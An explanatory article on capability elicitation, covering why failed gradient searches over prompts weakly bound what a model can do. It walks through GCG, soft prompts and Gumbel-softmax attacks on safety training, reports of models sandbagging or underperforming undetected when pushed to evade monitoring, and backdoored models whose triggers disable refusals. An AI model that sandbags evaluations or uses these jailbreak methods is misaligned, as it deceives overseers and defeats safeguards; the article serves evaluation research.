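# Why gradient search over prompts and activations can miss capabilities a model has

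## What a failed search is supposed to show

Capability elicitation is the part of AI testing that tries to get a model to show what it can do. A language model's answers depend heavily on how a request is worded, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do a task has to look for wording that works. An evaluator with access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can automate much of this work with a gradient search. The search starts from an arbitrary prompt, calculates which small changes would bring the model closer to doing the task, makes a change, and repeats. If the model still fails after thousands of steps, the evaluator may conclude that it cannot do the task.

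Developers decide what to train and release partly on measurements of dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that failing to elicit those capabilities could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions. In its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered whether the model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Anthropic had trained the model to do well on mathematics and software tasks like the ones in its capability evaluations, so it judged that the model was unlikely to be able to sandbag on them. That training changed the model's weights, which a prompt search leaves alone, but roughly the same reasoning applies to both. If a strong optimiser pushed for good performance, the performance it got is probably close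 to the best the model can do. Anthropic found sandbagging harder to rule out on evaluations of sabotage skills, though it still thought it unlikely.

### The parts of a gradient search

For example, an evaluator might test a harmless task, translating single French words into English, by looking for ten tokens of text to put in front of each French word. A token is a unit of text from the model's fixed vocabulary, either a short word or a piece of a longer one; a model might read "dishwasher" as "dish" followed by "washer". Each token enters the model as an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, often several thousand long. The model's layers turn these vectors into further vectors, and the values computed along the way are its activations. After "chien", some pattern in the activations might correspond to the idea of a dog. At the end, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary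 a probability of coming next.

The objective, or loss, is the number the search is designed to lower. A natural choice for this task is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 2% after "chien", the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At 90% it is about 0.1. The evaluator averages the loss over many French words, so a low average loss requires a prefix that works in general.

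The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, that give how fast the loss would change if that number moved slightly. If the slope for one number in an embedding is −2, then raising that number by 0.01 lowers the loss by roughly 0.02. One backward pass through the model computes all the slopes, which helps because there are far too many prompts to try them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> different ten-token prefixes, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that the possible strings of 20 tokens vastly outnumber the particles in the known universe.

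However, gradients are accurate only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Some searches still use gradients as a rough guide to which swaps to test. Others optimise the input vectors without requiring them to match real tokens, which produces a soft prompt, or leave the prompt unchanged and add a steering vector to the activations.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

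Whether a search has missed a capability depends on what it means for a model to have one that it does not show. Greenblatt and colleagues offer informal definitions, as they knew of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. In their example of translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knew no French could look up the answers.

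A capability is *hidden* when the model has it but the evaluator does not know which prompt brings it out. The same capability can be hidden from an outside auditor but not from a developer who knows the right prompt. A capability can be hidden without any intent to conceal it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who happened to write that way would have underestimated those models. A model can also hide a capability deliberately. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected.

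This definition depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Most people would probably allow a prompt that gives five French words with their translations, because those examples do not supply the translation of a sixth. But five worked examples of a simple cipher might teach the model the entire skill. Prompts found by a machine are even harder to judge, because they often look like gibberish and nobody can tell what they supply by reading them. The problem is acute for soft prompts, because ten vectors of 4,000 numbers each contain 40,000 adjustable numbers, enough to store part of the dictionary.

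The definition also covers what a user could get by prompting and what a misaligned model could do by itself, but it purposely excludes capabilities that a little further training (fine-tuning) would bring out. This is a serious omission for a model that anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) stresses that people who hold the weights can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards or add harmful capabilities. Even if no prompt brings out a capability, the model might be only a few training steps away from it.

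Greenblatt and colleagues note that the definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability. One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that the model has it, but to rule it out, an evaluator would have to know that every reasonable prompt fails, including the ones that are hard to find.

In Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, the model reached a 427-fold speedup on a kernel optimisation task, which asks it to make a piece of low-level code run faster. It did so with a novel scaffold (the software around a model that prompts it and runs its tools). The speedup was more than double what the model had reached with the standard setup, and Anthropic took this as a sign that tooling, rather than a basic limit of the model, was holding performance down. A scaffold adds more than wording, so the case does not fit the definition of possession exactly. Still, anyone who took the standard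 result as the model's limit would have underestimated the speedup it could reach by more than half.

### The inference, premise by premise

An evaluator who moves from "the search found nothing" to "the model lacks the capability" relies on four premises, usually without stating them.

1. The objective is low when the model shows the capability.
2. If the model possesses the capability, the space searched contains something that elicits it.
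3. The optimiser finds such a thing if it exists.
4. The budget was large enough for the optimiser to do so.

Therefore, since the search found nothing, the model lacks the capability.

The argument is valid. If the model had the capability, some input in the space would elicit it, that input would score well, and the optimiser would have found it within the budget. The optimiser found no such input, so the model lacks the capability. Any doubt must therefore be about the premises, and each can be false while the other three are true.

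Premise 1 fails when the objective measures something other than the skill. For example, if the loss counts only "dog" as correct, it stays high even when the model translates the word as "a dog" or "hound". The premise is especially likely to fail for tasks with many steps, because the evaluator usually has to score a short piece of text, such as the opening words of a good answer, instead of the finished work.

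Premise 2 fails if the search space is too small. The model might translate well only after seeing several worked examples, which don't fit in ten tokens. Searching only over real tokens can also be too restrictive, because a soft prompt may elicit the behaviour with vectors that lie between token embeddings when no sequence of real tokens of the same length does.

Premise 3 is the one people most readily grant to gradient methods, because gradients were used to train the model and so might be expected to work well for searching it. But training adjusted every weight over an enormous body of text, while a prompt search adjusts a handful of tokens, and the slope at the current prompt may not point toward a good prompt far away. The search can settle in a local minimum, a prompt that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. Narrow triggers are even harder to find.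 If a behaviour appears only when the prompt contains one exact phrase, a near miss may score no better than random text, and then the slopes don't indicate where the phrase is.

The budget in premise 4 includes the number of steps in each run and the number of restarts, which are fresh runs from other starting points. Premise 4 is hard to separate from premise 3, because almost any method satisfies premise 3 given unlimited time. Even blind guessing would eventually find a ten-token prompt. In practice the two premises are true or false together, and the useful question is what this optimiser would have found with the budget the evaluator actually used.

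*Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper about how learning systems generalise, describes the same failures beyond prompts, in neural networks and in searches over symbolic rules. Both can miss a correct solution that is within reach because there is too little time, the signal doesn't single out the right answer, or the available computation doesn't cover the space.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the corresponding argument for fine-tuning, in which a developer says that training would have removed any underperformance. This argument depends on the claims that the training signal penalises underperformance and that training removes any underperformance the signal penalises. These correspond closely to the premises about the objective and the optimiser. The post is less concerned with models that strategically interfere with their own training than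 with "more boring failures", such as a method that needs more data than anyone has collected. It concludes that the effectiveness of elicitation is "a messy empirical question", which seems right for prompt search as well.

How much a failed premise matters depends on what the null result is used to show. Redwood Research distinguishes two uses. The first is to bound what a human adversary could get the model to do, which only requires the evaluator's search to be better than the adversary's. The second is to bound what the model might do when some input in ordinary use happens to unlock the behaviour. In that case, there is no adversary's search to compare with the evaluator's. The four-premise argument is meant to support a stronger conclusion than either of these, that the model lacks the capability.

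### How much a null result weighs

A successful search is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If the search produces a prefix and the model then translates French words that were not used in the search, the evaluator has seen the capability, however poor the optimiser was and however little compute the search used.

A search needs a safeguard because it can also succeed by forcing an answer. A prefix that makes the model print "dog" whatever follows it will score perfectly on "chien" even if the model knows no French. Che and colleagues therefore optimised each attack to work across all prompts, so that they could attribute a success to the model's capability.

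A failed search comes with no such check. It directly shows that the model can do at least as much as the best prompt brought out, which is a lower bound, but the evaluator wanted an upper bound. The gap between the two can be wide. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) examined a version of Llama-3-8B after training meant to erase some of its knowledge of biology. Two methods without gradients recovered nothing, while a gradient search raised accuracy from 27% to 62%.

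A null result is still evidence. Its strength depends on one quantity, the probability *s* that the search would have succeeded had the capability been there. Let *p* be the probability that the evaluator gave to the capability before the search, and assume that the search never reports a capability that is absent. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model possesses the capability even though the search failed:

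P(present | null result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

Here *p*(1 − *s*) is the chance that the model has the capability and the search misses it, and 1 − *p* is the chance that the model lacks it. Suppose the evaluator starts at 50% and the search finds nothing. If the search finds present capabilities 90% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If it finds them only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing from the same negative result.

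| Probability before the search | *s* = 10% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 90% | *s* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

What a failed search shows depends as much on the starting probability as on the search. If a model was 90% likely to have a capability, perhaps because a slightly smaller model from the same family has it, then even after a search with a 90% success rate fails, the odds that the model has it are nearly even. The right starting probability for hidden capabilities in general is hard to estimate. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that only a few natural cases of failed elicitation were known, so they built artificial ones, password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The short list of known cases might mean that such failures are rare, or that they are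 hard to notice.

The four premises enter the formula through *s*, since the search succeeds only if all of them hold. This means *s* can be much lower than the evaluator's confidence in each premise. If an evaluator is 90% sure of every premise, given that the ones before it hold, *s* is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. A null result then lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 26%.

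Often the evaluator does not know *s*. Suppose it is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, which averages to 50%. One failed search then lowers an even chance that the model has the capability to 33%. A second failure of the same search lowers it only to 29%, because the first failure already made it more likely that *s* is 10%. Two unrelated searches, each with a 50% success rate, would lower it to 20% if both failed.

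The failed run itself gives little evidence about which kind it is. A loss that levels off at 3.9 looks the same whether the model knows no French or the optimiser is stuck. To estimate *s*, an evaluator has to run the method on problems known to have a solution and count how often it finds one.

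## How gradient search over prompts works

How often a search finds a capability the model has depends first on how the search moves from one prompt to the next. This step is difficult in text because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a prompt can only change by whole tokens. Search methods differ mainly in how they handle this mismatch.

A harmless example of gradient search over prompts is finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that responds to some pattern in the input. Researchers often get features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, describes these directions as attractive targets because each one ideally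 corresponds to a single concept, making it more precise than a neuron. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) ran such searches on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One of its target features activates on words like "bit" and "little", and another on "syn" and its spelling variants. The loss is the negative of the feature's activation, so lowering the loss raises the activation.

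The usual way to find text that strongly activates a feature is to run the model on a large body of writing and note which passages activate the feature most. This can only find text that somebody has already written. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives the example of a neuron linked to the word "race" in a small network trained on image captions. The best match in the captions was about horses, while optimisation produced text that mixed horses with motorcycles and activated the neuron more strongly.

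### Why text has no small steps

Plain gradient descent repeatedly changes every number in the input a little, in the direction that lowers the loss. This works on images because a pixel's brightness can go from 0.50 to 0.51 and the result is still an image.

Tokens are discrete, so a search can't change one by a small amount. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, but the numbering is arbitrary, and token 4,812 may have nothing to do with token 4,813. Embeddings are continuous, but only about 100,000 points in a space of thousands of dimensions belong to actual tokens. If a search moves the embedding of "little" by 0.01, the new point belongs to no token, and rounding to the nearest token will almost certainly give "little" again.

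### Estimating the effect of a swap

Searches that swap one token for another all rely on the same estimate. Let **e** be the embedding of the current token at some position, **e′** the embedding of a possible replacement, and **g** the gradient of the loss with respect to **e**. Then

loss after the swap ≈ current loss + **g** · (**e′** − **e**)

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The formula is a first-order approximation, which assumes the loss keeps its current slope all the way from the old embedding to the new one.

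Many papers write the estimate in a different form, which *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) shows to be equivalent. They represent a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, where that token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Cardoso and colleagues explain that multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking up the token's embedding, but the multiplication has a gradient and the lookup doesn't. The gradient then contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, equal to **g** · **e′**. Subtracting the current token's number gives the estimate above. This shifts all the candidates at a position equally, so a search that only ranks tokens within a position can leave it out.

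A ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow about a million single-token swaps, and testing them all exactly would take about a million forward passes through the model. Estimating their effects takes only one forward and one backward pass, to get the gradients at all ten positions, plus a set of dot products. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reports that scoring the whole vocabulary at a position this way took less computation than one forward pass for every model considered.

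An example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the current token is at (0, 0), the feature's activation is 5, and the gradient of the loss is (−1, 0.5). Token A is at (2, 0), so its predicted change in loss is (−1 × 2) + (0.5 × 0) = −2. Token B is at (0, −1), so its predicted change is (−1 × 0) + (0.5 × −1) = −0.5. Token A looks like the better replacement because its predicted decrease in loss is four times as large.

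Now suppose the true loss at (*x*, *y*) is −5 − *x* + 0.5*y* + 0.75*x*² + 0.1*y*². At (0, 0) this has the gradient given above, but the squared terms change the gradient away from that point.

| | Embedding | Predicted activation | Exact activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | (0, 0) | – | 5 |
| Token A | (2, 0) | 7 | 4 |
| Token B | (0, −1) | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Swapping in token A raises the loss by 1, and swapping in token B lowers it by 0.4. Moving toward A lowers the loss at first, as the gradient indicates, but the loss reaches its lowest point a third of the way there and then rises. Token B is closer to the current token, and the loss curves less in its direction, so the gradient's estimate for B is nearly correct.

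### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to fool a classifier that read news stories character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one story switched the classifier from 57% confidence that the story was world news to 95% confidence that it was science and technology. HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible character flip from one forward and one backward pass. To make several flips, it keeps the few most promising sequences and recalculates the gradient after each flip. It ranks flips by the estimate alone, so in the example above it would have chosen token A.

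Wallace and colleagues searched for a short phrase that works on a whole dataset, rather than changes to a single text, so they averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs. They used the gradient estimate only to shortlist the most promising tokens at each position, then chose among those tokens by measuring the actual loss each one gave on the batch.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) used the method to find out what models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in text, had learned before any fine-tuning. AutoPrompt picks one position in the prompt, shortlists the *k* tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on each of the *k* resulting prompts and keeps the best prompt.

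When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, BERT scored 63% with a handwritten prompt and 82% with one that AutoPrompt found. RoBERTa went from 85% to 91%, and its best prompt put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. The researchers also used labelled reviews to select which words in the blank counted as positive or negative, so the search supplied these answer words as well as the prompt. But five tokens and a few answer words can't hold much knowledge of film reviews, so most of the skill must have been in the model already.

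Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) differs from AutoPrompt only in that it spreads the replacements it tests in each step across all positions in the prompt, rather than testing them at a single position. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG to attack models' safety training, but it works for any objective that has a gradient. The two methods use about the same amount of compute per step, yet when Zou and colleagues tried to make a model produce an exact string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%. A likely reason is that AutoPrompt wastes a step whenever it picks a position where no replacement helps.

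*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) later adapted GCG to search for text that activates neurons and other internal directions. This version also rewards fluency, since plain GCG tends to produce gibberish.

### One iteration of GCG

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework that brings many of these searches together, give GCG's original settings as a 20-token prompt, 256 shortlisted tokens per position, 512 candidates per step and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one step of a search for text that activates the "little" feature would go like this:

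1. Run the model forward and backward on the current prompt. This gives an estimate for every token at every position, or 2 million in all.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose estimates promise the largest drop in loss. That leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 candidates from these at random, by picking a position and then a token from its shortlist. Each candidate differs from the current prompt by one token.
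4. Run the model on all 512 candidates and measure how strongly each one activates the feature.
5. Make the candidate with the highest activation the new prompt.

If tokens A and B from the example were both among the candidates, step 4 would show that A is a bad swap, and GCG would choose B. GCG uses the gradient only to pick which swaps to test, so it may never test a good swap that has a poor estimate. Ciosek and colleagues replaced the real gradient with a rough prediction of it, kept the exact tests, and found that the search succeeded about as often.

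Each candidate changes only one token because swaps interact. The estimate for each swap assumes the rest of the prompt stays the same, and two swaps that each help alone may do harm together. *BayesPO* (2026), which describes a search for task instructions, reports the same problem. Changing many tokens at once made the objective fluctuate, and the search rejected most proposals. The search therefore changes one position at a time, in random order.

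In Zou and colleagues' original algorithm, the best candidate replaces the current prompt even if it is worse. If token A were the only candidate in the example, the activation would fall from 5 to 4. The last prompt is not always the best, so it makes sense to record the best prompt so far.

Over 500 steps, GCG tests 256,000 candidates exactly, out of 10<sup>100</sup> possible 20-token prompts, so the search depends on each step leading somewhere useful.

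GCG is still close to the best of these methods. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave 14 of them the same amount of computation on four open models and ranked them by how far they lowered the loss on a text-forcing task. HotFlip came last. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, and the top two methods were small variations on it. The best, PAL, slightly changes how GCG samples candidates and had an average rank of about 3. An evaluator's search with standard GCG could therefore fail because of a detail in how it samples candidates.

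### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors used in place of prompt tokens, usually put before the rest of the input. The vectors can take any value, so ordinary gradient descent works on them without token swaps. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained such vectors to steer a model toward a task while leaving all of its weights unchanged.

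A search for inputs that activate the "little" feature might start with ten random vectors and adjust them until the activation stops rising. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a simpler version, which optimised a single input vector for each of 924 neurons. The activation had reliably levelled off after 5,000 steps.

In the two-dimensional example, gradient descent would end up at about (0.67, −2.5), where the activation is nearly 6.0. That is higher than token B's 5.4, but there is no token at that point. The search produces a list of vectors, which an evaluator with access to the weights can feed into the model but a user cannot type. Rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens can undo much of the search's improvement.

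### Sharpening a distribution over tokens

Another continuous method stays closer to text. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score at every position, so a ten-token prompt has a million scores if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the scores at each position into probabilities. At each position, the model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If one token has all the probability, the average is that token's embedding. The scores can change by small amounts, so gradient descent works on them too.

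However, the best average may be a blend of tokens. In the example, a mixture of roughly 27% token A and 73% token B gives an activation of about 5.6, which is higher than either token gives alone. A search that stopped there would return a mixture that doesn't correspond to any text.

Gumbel-softmax, the subject of *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), pushes the search toward single tokens. It adds fresh random noise to each score and divides the result by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. The weight on token *j* becomes

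*w<sub>j</sub>* = exp((*θ<sub>j</sub>* + *n<sub>j</sub>*) / *T*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp((*θ<sub>k</sub>* + *n<sub>k</sub>*) / *T*)

where *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the token's score, *n<sub>j</sub>* is the noise and *T* is the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are in the running and that, with the noise added, their scores are 2 and 1. At a temperature of 5 the weights are 55% and 45%, at 1 they are 73% and 27%, and at 0.2 they are 99.3% and 0.7%. Close to zero, the token with the highest noisy score takes all the weight. The noise comes from a distribution chosen so that each token wins exactly as often as its softmax probability says it should. At low temperatures, then, the model sees something very close to real tokens drawn at random, and the scores still have a gradient.

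Poerner and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it slowly, so that the search could mix words early but had to settle on single words later. For one neuron that responds to food, the best five words in their captions were "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. Their search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with an activation of 64.5. (The misspelling was in the model's vocabulary.) They also tried optimising vectors freely and using softmax without the noise, but neither did as well as searching the captions.

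In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) kept the final probabilities and sampled whole texts from them. Some samples failed even after the search had lowered the loss, because that loss was computed on blended inputs and only approximates the loss on real text, so they kept sampling until a text worked or they reached a limit. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking, methods that search over continuous inputs and then convert them to tokens were below most of the others.

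### What the user has to choose

| Method | What the search changes | What it returns | Settings of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | One token per step | A sequence of tokens | Shortlist size, candidates per step |
| Soft prompt | Every vector, slightly | Vectors that match no text | Step size |
| Gumbel-softmax | The score of every token at every position | Probabilities from which to pick or draw text | Step size, temperature |

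With any of these methods, the user also has to choose the prompt's length, position and starting value, and the number of steps to run.

The length of the prompt can matter a great deal. Wallace and colleagues searched for words that would make a classifier mistake positive film reviews for negative ones. Adding one word cut its accuracy on the positive reviews from 86% to 46%, while three words cut it to 29% and ten words to 13%. For soft prompts, the effect of length depends on the model. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, reports that the largest version of Google's T5 model did equally well with 5 vectors and with 150, while a smaller version kept improving up to about 20 vectors.

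In models like Gemma, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the search measures the feature at a certain token, later tokens can't affect the measurement, so their gradient is zero. Cardoso and colleagues measured the feature at the last token so that the whole prompt could contribute.

Wallace and colleagues started their search from the word "the" repeated several times and found that more elaborate starting points worked about as well. Shin and colleagues started from a row of blanks, and Ciosek and colleagues from ten exclamation marks. The starting point seems to matter more when the target is an internal feature. Cardoso and colleagues found that it strongly affected whether GCG reached a high activation.

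The number of steps and candidates largely determines how long a search takes. With the original settings, a GCG run on a model with 12 billion parameters took Ben-Tov and Sharif about an hour on one GPU. Cardoso and colleagues needed a quick search because they had hundreds of features to cover. Their method, which combines GCG's swaps with a gradient-free search, used ten-token prompts, 32 candidates per iteration and 25 iterations, and a run took about 80 seconds. Because searches differ this much, a null result means little without the settings.

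A search for a prompt that makes a model good at a task, such as translating French words, also needs examples of the task. Shin and colleagues used one batch of examples to shortlist tokens and another to choose among them. They picked the final prompt by its score on a third set and measured its accuracy on a fourth, so that they would not mistake a prompt that only worked on the search examples for evidence of a skill.

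## Tests in which an answer is known to exist

A known-answer test checks whether a search is strong enough that its failure to find a solution is evidence that none exists. The evaluator runs the search on problems known to have solutions, so any failure is due to the search. The share of these problems it solves estimates *s*, the probability that the search succeeds when a solution exists.

For the French task, an evaluator might already know a ten-token prefix that makes the model translate well. The evaluator would withhold that prefix from the search and check whether the search finds it or another that works equally well.

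### Where the method comes from

The method comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers who propose a defence against such images usually attack their own classifier with a gradient search and report that the attack rarely succeeds. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to check these reports.

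One test replaces only the last layer of the defended classifier, training the new layer to distinguish slightly changed copies of an image from copies changed by the largest amount the attack may use. Every copy at that limit is an adversarial example for the modified classifier, so a strong enough attack must succeed.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published evaluations, and in 11 the attack fell short of the 95% success rate needed to pass. In one case it succeeded only 4% of the time. The code had a bug that changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time in the test. Against the original defence, the repaired attack cut the classifier's accuracy from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

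Two faulty evaluations still passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had run it with the wrong labels, a mistake that the modified classifier could not reveal. In the other, the test was so easy that random changes to the image succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend running a random search with about the same number of tries. If the gradient search does no better than the random search, passing the test is little evidence that the gradient search works.

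Their method plants a solution, which requires altering the model. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) look for solutions that already exist. They test every point on a grid around an image, find the regions where the classifier errs, and use those regions to check whether an evaluation was correct. The sweep relies on a deterministic classifier, because a randomised one can give different answers at the same point.

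### One-in-a-million prompts

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, applied these tests to language models. They had first tried to make models produce toxic words by adding up to 30 tokens to a user's message. They searched for these tokens with ARCA, which swaps tokens and predates GCG, and with GBDA, the Gumbel-softmax method of Guo and colleagues. ARCA succeeded up to 61% of the time on LLaMA, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with further training that discouraged such output. GBDA succeeded at most 1% of the time on Vicuna. These low rates could mean that the training had made Vicuna robust, or that the searches had missed prompts that work.

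To check whether the searches were too weak, Carlini and colleagues built tests on GPT-2, a small older model, with harmless rare words as targets. They took a snippet of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of it, and recorded which token the model produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. The search is then given the closing bracket as its target and has to find any text that produces it when placed before "Barack". A solution is known to exist because brute force has already found one.

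Carlini and colleagues set the difficulty so that about one sequence in a million worked. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so a two-token test still has roughly 2,500 answers. The number of tokens the search could choose ranged from 2 to 20 across eight sets of tests. They also tried making the tests easier by letting the searches use more tokens than the known solution needed.

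| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times | 30.6% | 9.5% |

When ARCA was allowed the same number of tokens as the known solution, it missed nearly nine in ten answers. If a search finds only 11% of the answers that exist, a null result lowers the probability that there is one from 50% to just 47%. With GBDA, a null result lowers it to 49%. Carlini and colleagues expected Vicuna to be harder to search than GPT-2, so the failed searches on Vicuna were almost no evidence that it was robust.

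Random guessing is a useful baseline here too. With its original settings, GCG tries 256,000 candidates in a run. The same number of random guesses would solve 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>256,000</sup>, or about 23%, of these tests. A gradient search that tries that many candidates should solve considerably more.

Carlini and colleagues then ran a similar attack on models that accept images as well as text. A vision network in these models turns the image into vectors, which enter the language model in the same way as token embeddings. Within 500 steps, ordinary gradient descent on the pixels made all four models (LLaMA Adapter, LLaVA and two versions of Mini GPT-4) produce the target words every time. Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA both use Vicuna as their language model, so some inputs do make Vicuna produce such words. However, those inputs were vectors, and it might be that no text has the same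 effect. Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that a better text search would succeed.

These pass rates do not apply to GCG, which came out later that year. Zou and colleagues used GCG to force a model to output exact strings and succeeded for 88% of them, but this was not a known-answer test because nobody knew whether a working prompt existed for the other 12%.

### Recovering a prompt from its output

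In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested GCG on problems with known answers. They gave a small model a prompt of one to ten random tokens and recorded the probability it assigned to every possible next token. They then used each search method to try to recover the prompt from those probabilities alone. Of 10,000 prompts, GCG recovered 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%. With a similar limit on computing time, their own method, SODA, recovered 79.5%. SODA works much like Gumbel-softmax, but without the noise.

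An evaluator who used GCG on this problem would therefore have had a very different *s* from one who used SODA. SODA's own success rate also varied with model size, prompt length and settings. It recovered 98.5% of five-token prompts from a model with 33 million parameters, but only 42% from a model with 3 billion. With ten-token prompts, the figures were 14% and zero. SODA also shrinks all its scores slightly at every step, and leaving this out cut its overall success rate from 79.5% to 20%. A pass rate measured with one model, prompt length and set of settings may be a poor guide to the rate with another.

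This test is stricter than elicitation requires, because only recovering the original prompt counts as success. The difference matters most when the search has access to the model's output text but not the probabilities. Many prompts can lead to the same text, and success rates in this setting fell to 3.6% for SODA and 1.7% for GCG. An evaluator who wants the model to translate French could use any of those prompts.

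Skapars and colleagues also propose using past success rates to interpret a failed search. SODA finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 iterations. If it finds nothing in that time, they conclude with 90% confidence that the output did not come from a four-token prompt. But that 90% is *s*, the rate at which the search succeeds when such a prompt exists. Bayes' rule gives a similar confidence only if, before the search, there was about an even chance that the output came from a four-token prompt.

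A known answer can also help show which step of a search went wrong. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a search that recovers a prompt from the model's activations, one token at a time. At each position, it optimises a vector and then tries the real tokens nearest to it. Because the correct activations are known, researchers can measure the chosen token's error separately from the vector's.

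### Planted triggers

To test whether a search can find answers too rare for brute force to find, researchers can train a behaviour into a model along with a trigger that sets it off, which is known as a backdoor. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and requests written in Gen-Z slang. The planted behaviours included answering ordinary questions in a very negative tone, labelling harmful requests as safe, and no longer refusing harmful requests.

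In these tests, the searcher knows the target behaviour and has the model's weights, but doesn't have the planted trigger or the training data. Hughes and colleagues used GCG to search for a five-token suffix, with up to 300 steps. Neither GCG nor the other gradient searches they tried recovered a planted trigger.

In a post about the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared GCG and a variant of it with a method based on curvature. GCG uses the gradient, which is a first derivative. The curvature method uses second derivatives to measure how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out a refusal. The researchers suspected that a planted trigger bypasses those weights, while other prompts that get past a refusal only weaken its output. The curvature method recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG and its variant.

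A simple scan also beat gradient search. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, attached each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Ranking first was sometimes weak evidence that a candidate was the trigger. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens also produced the behaviour.

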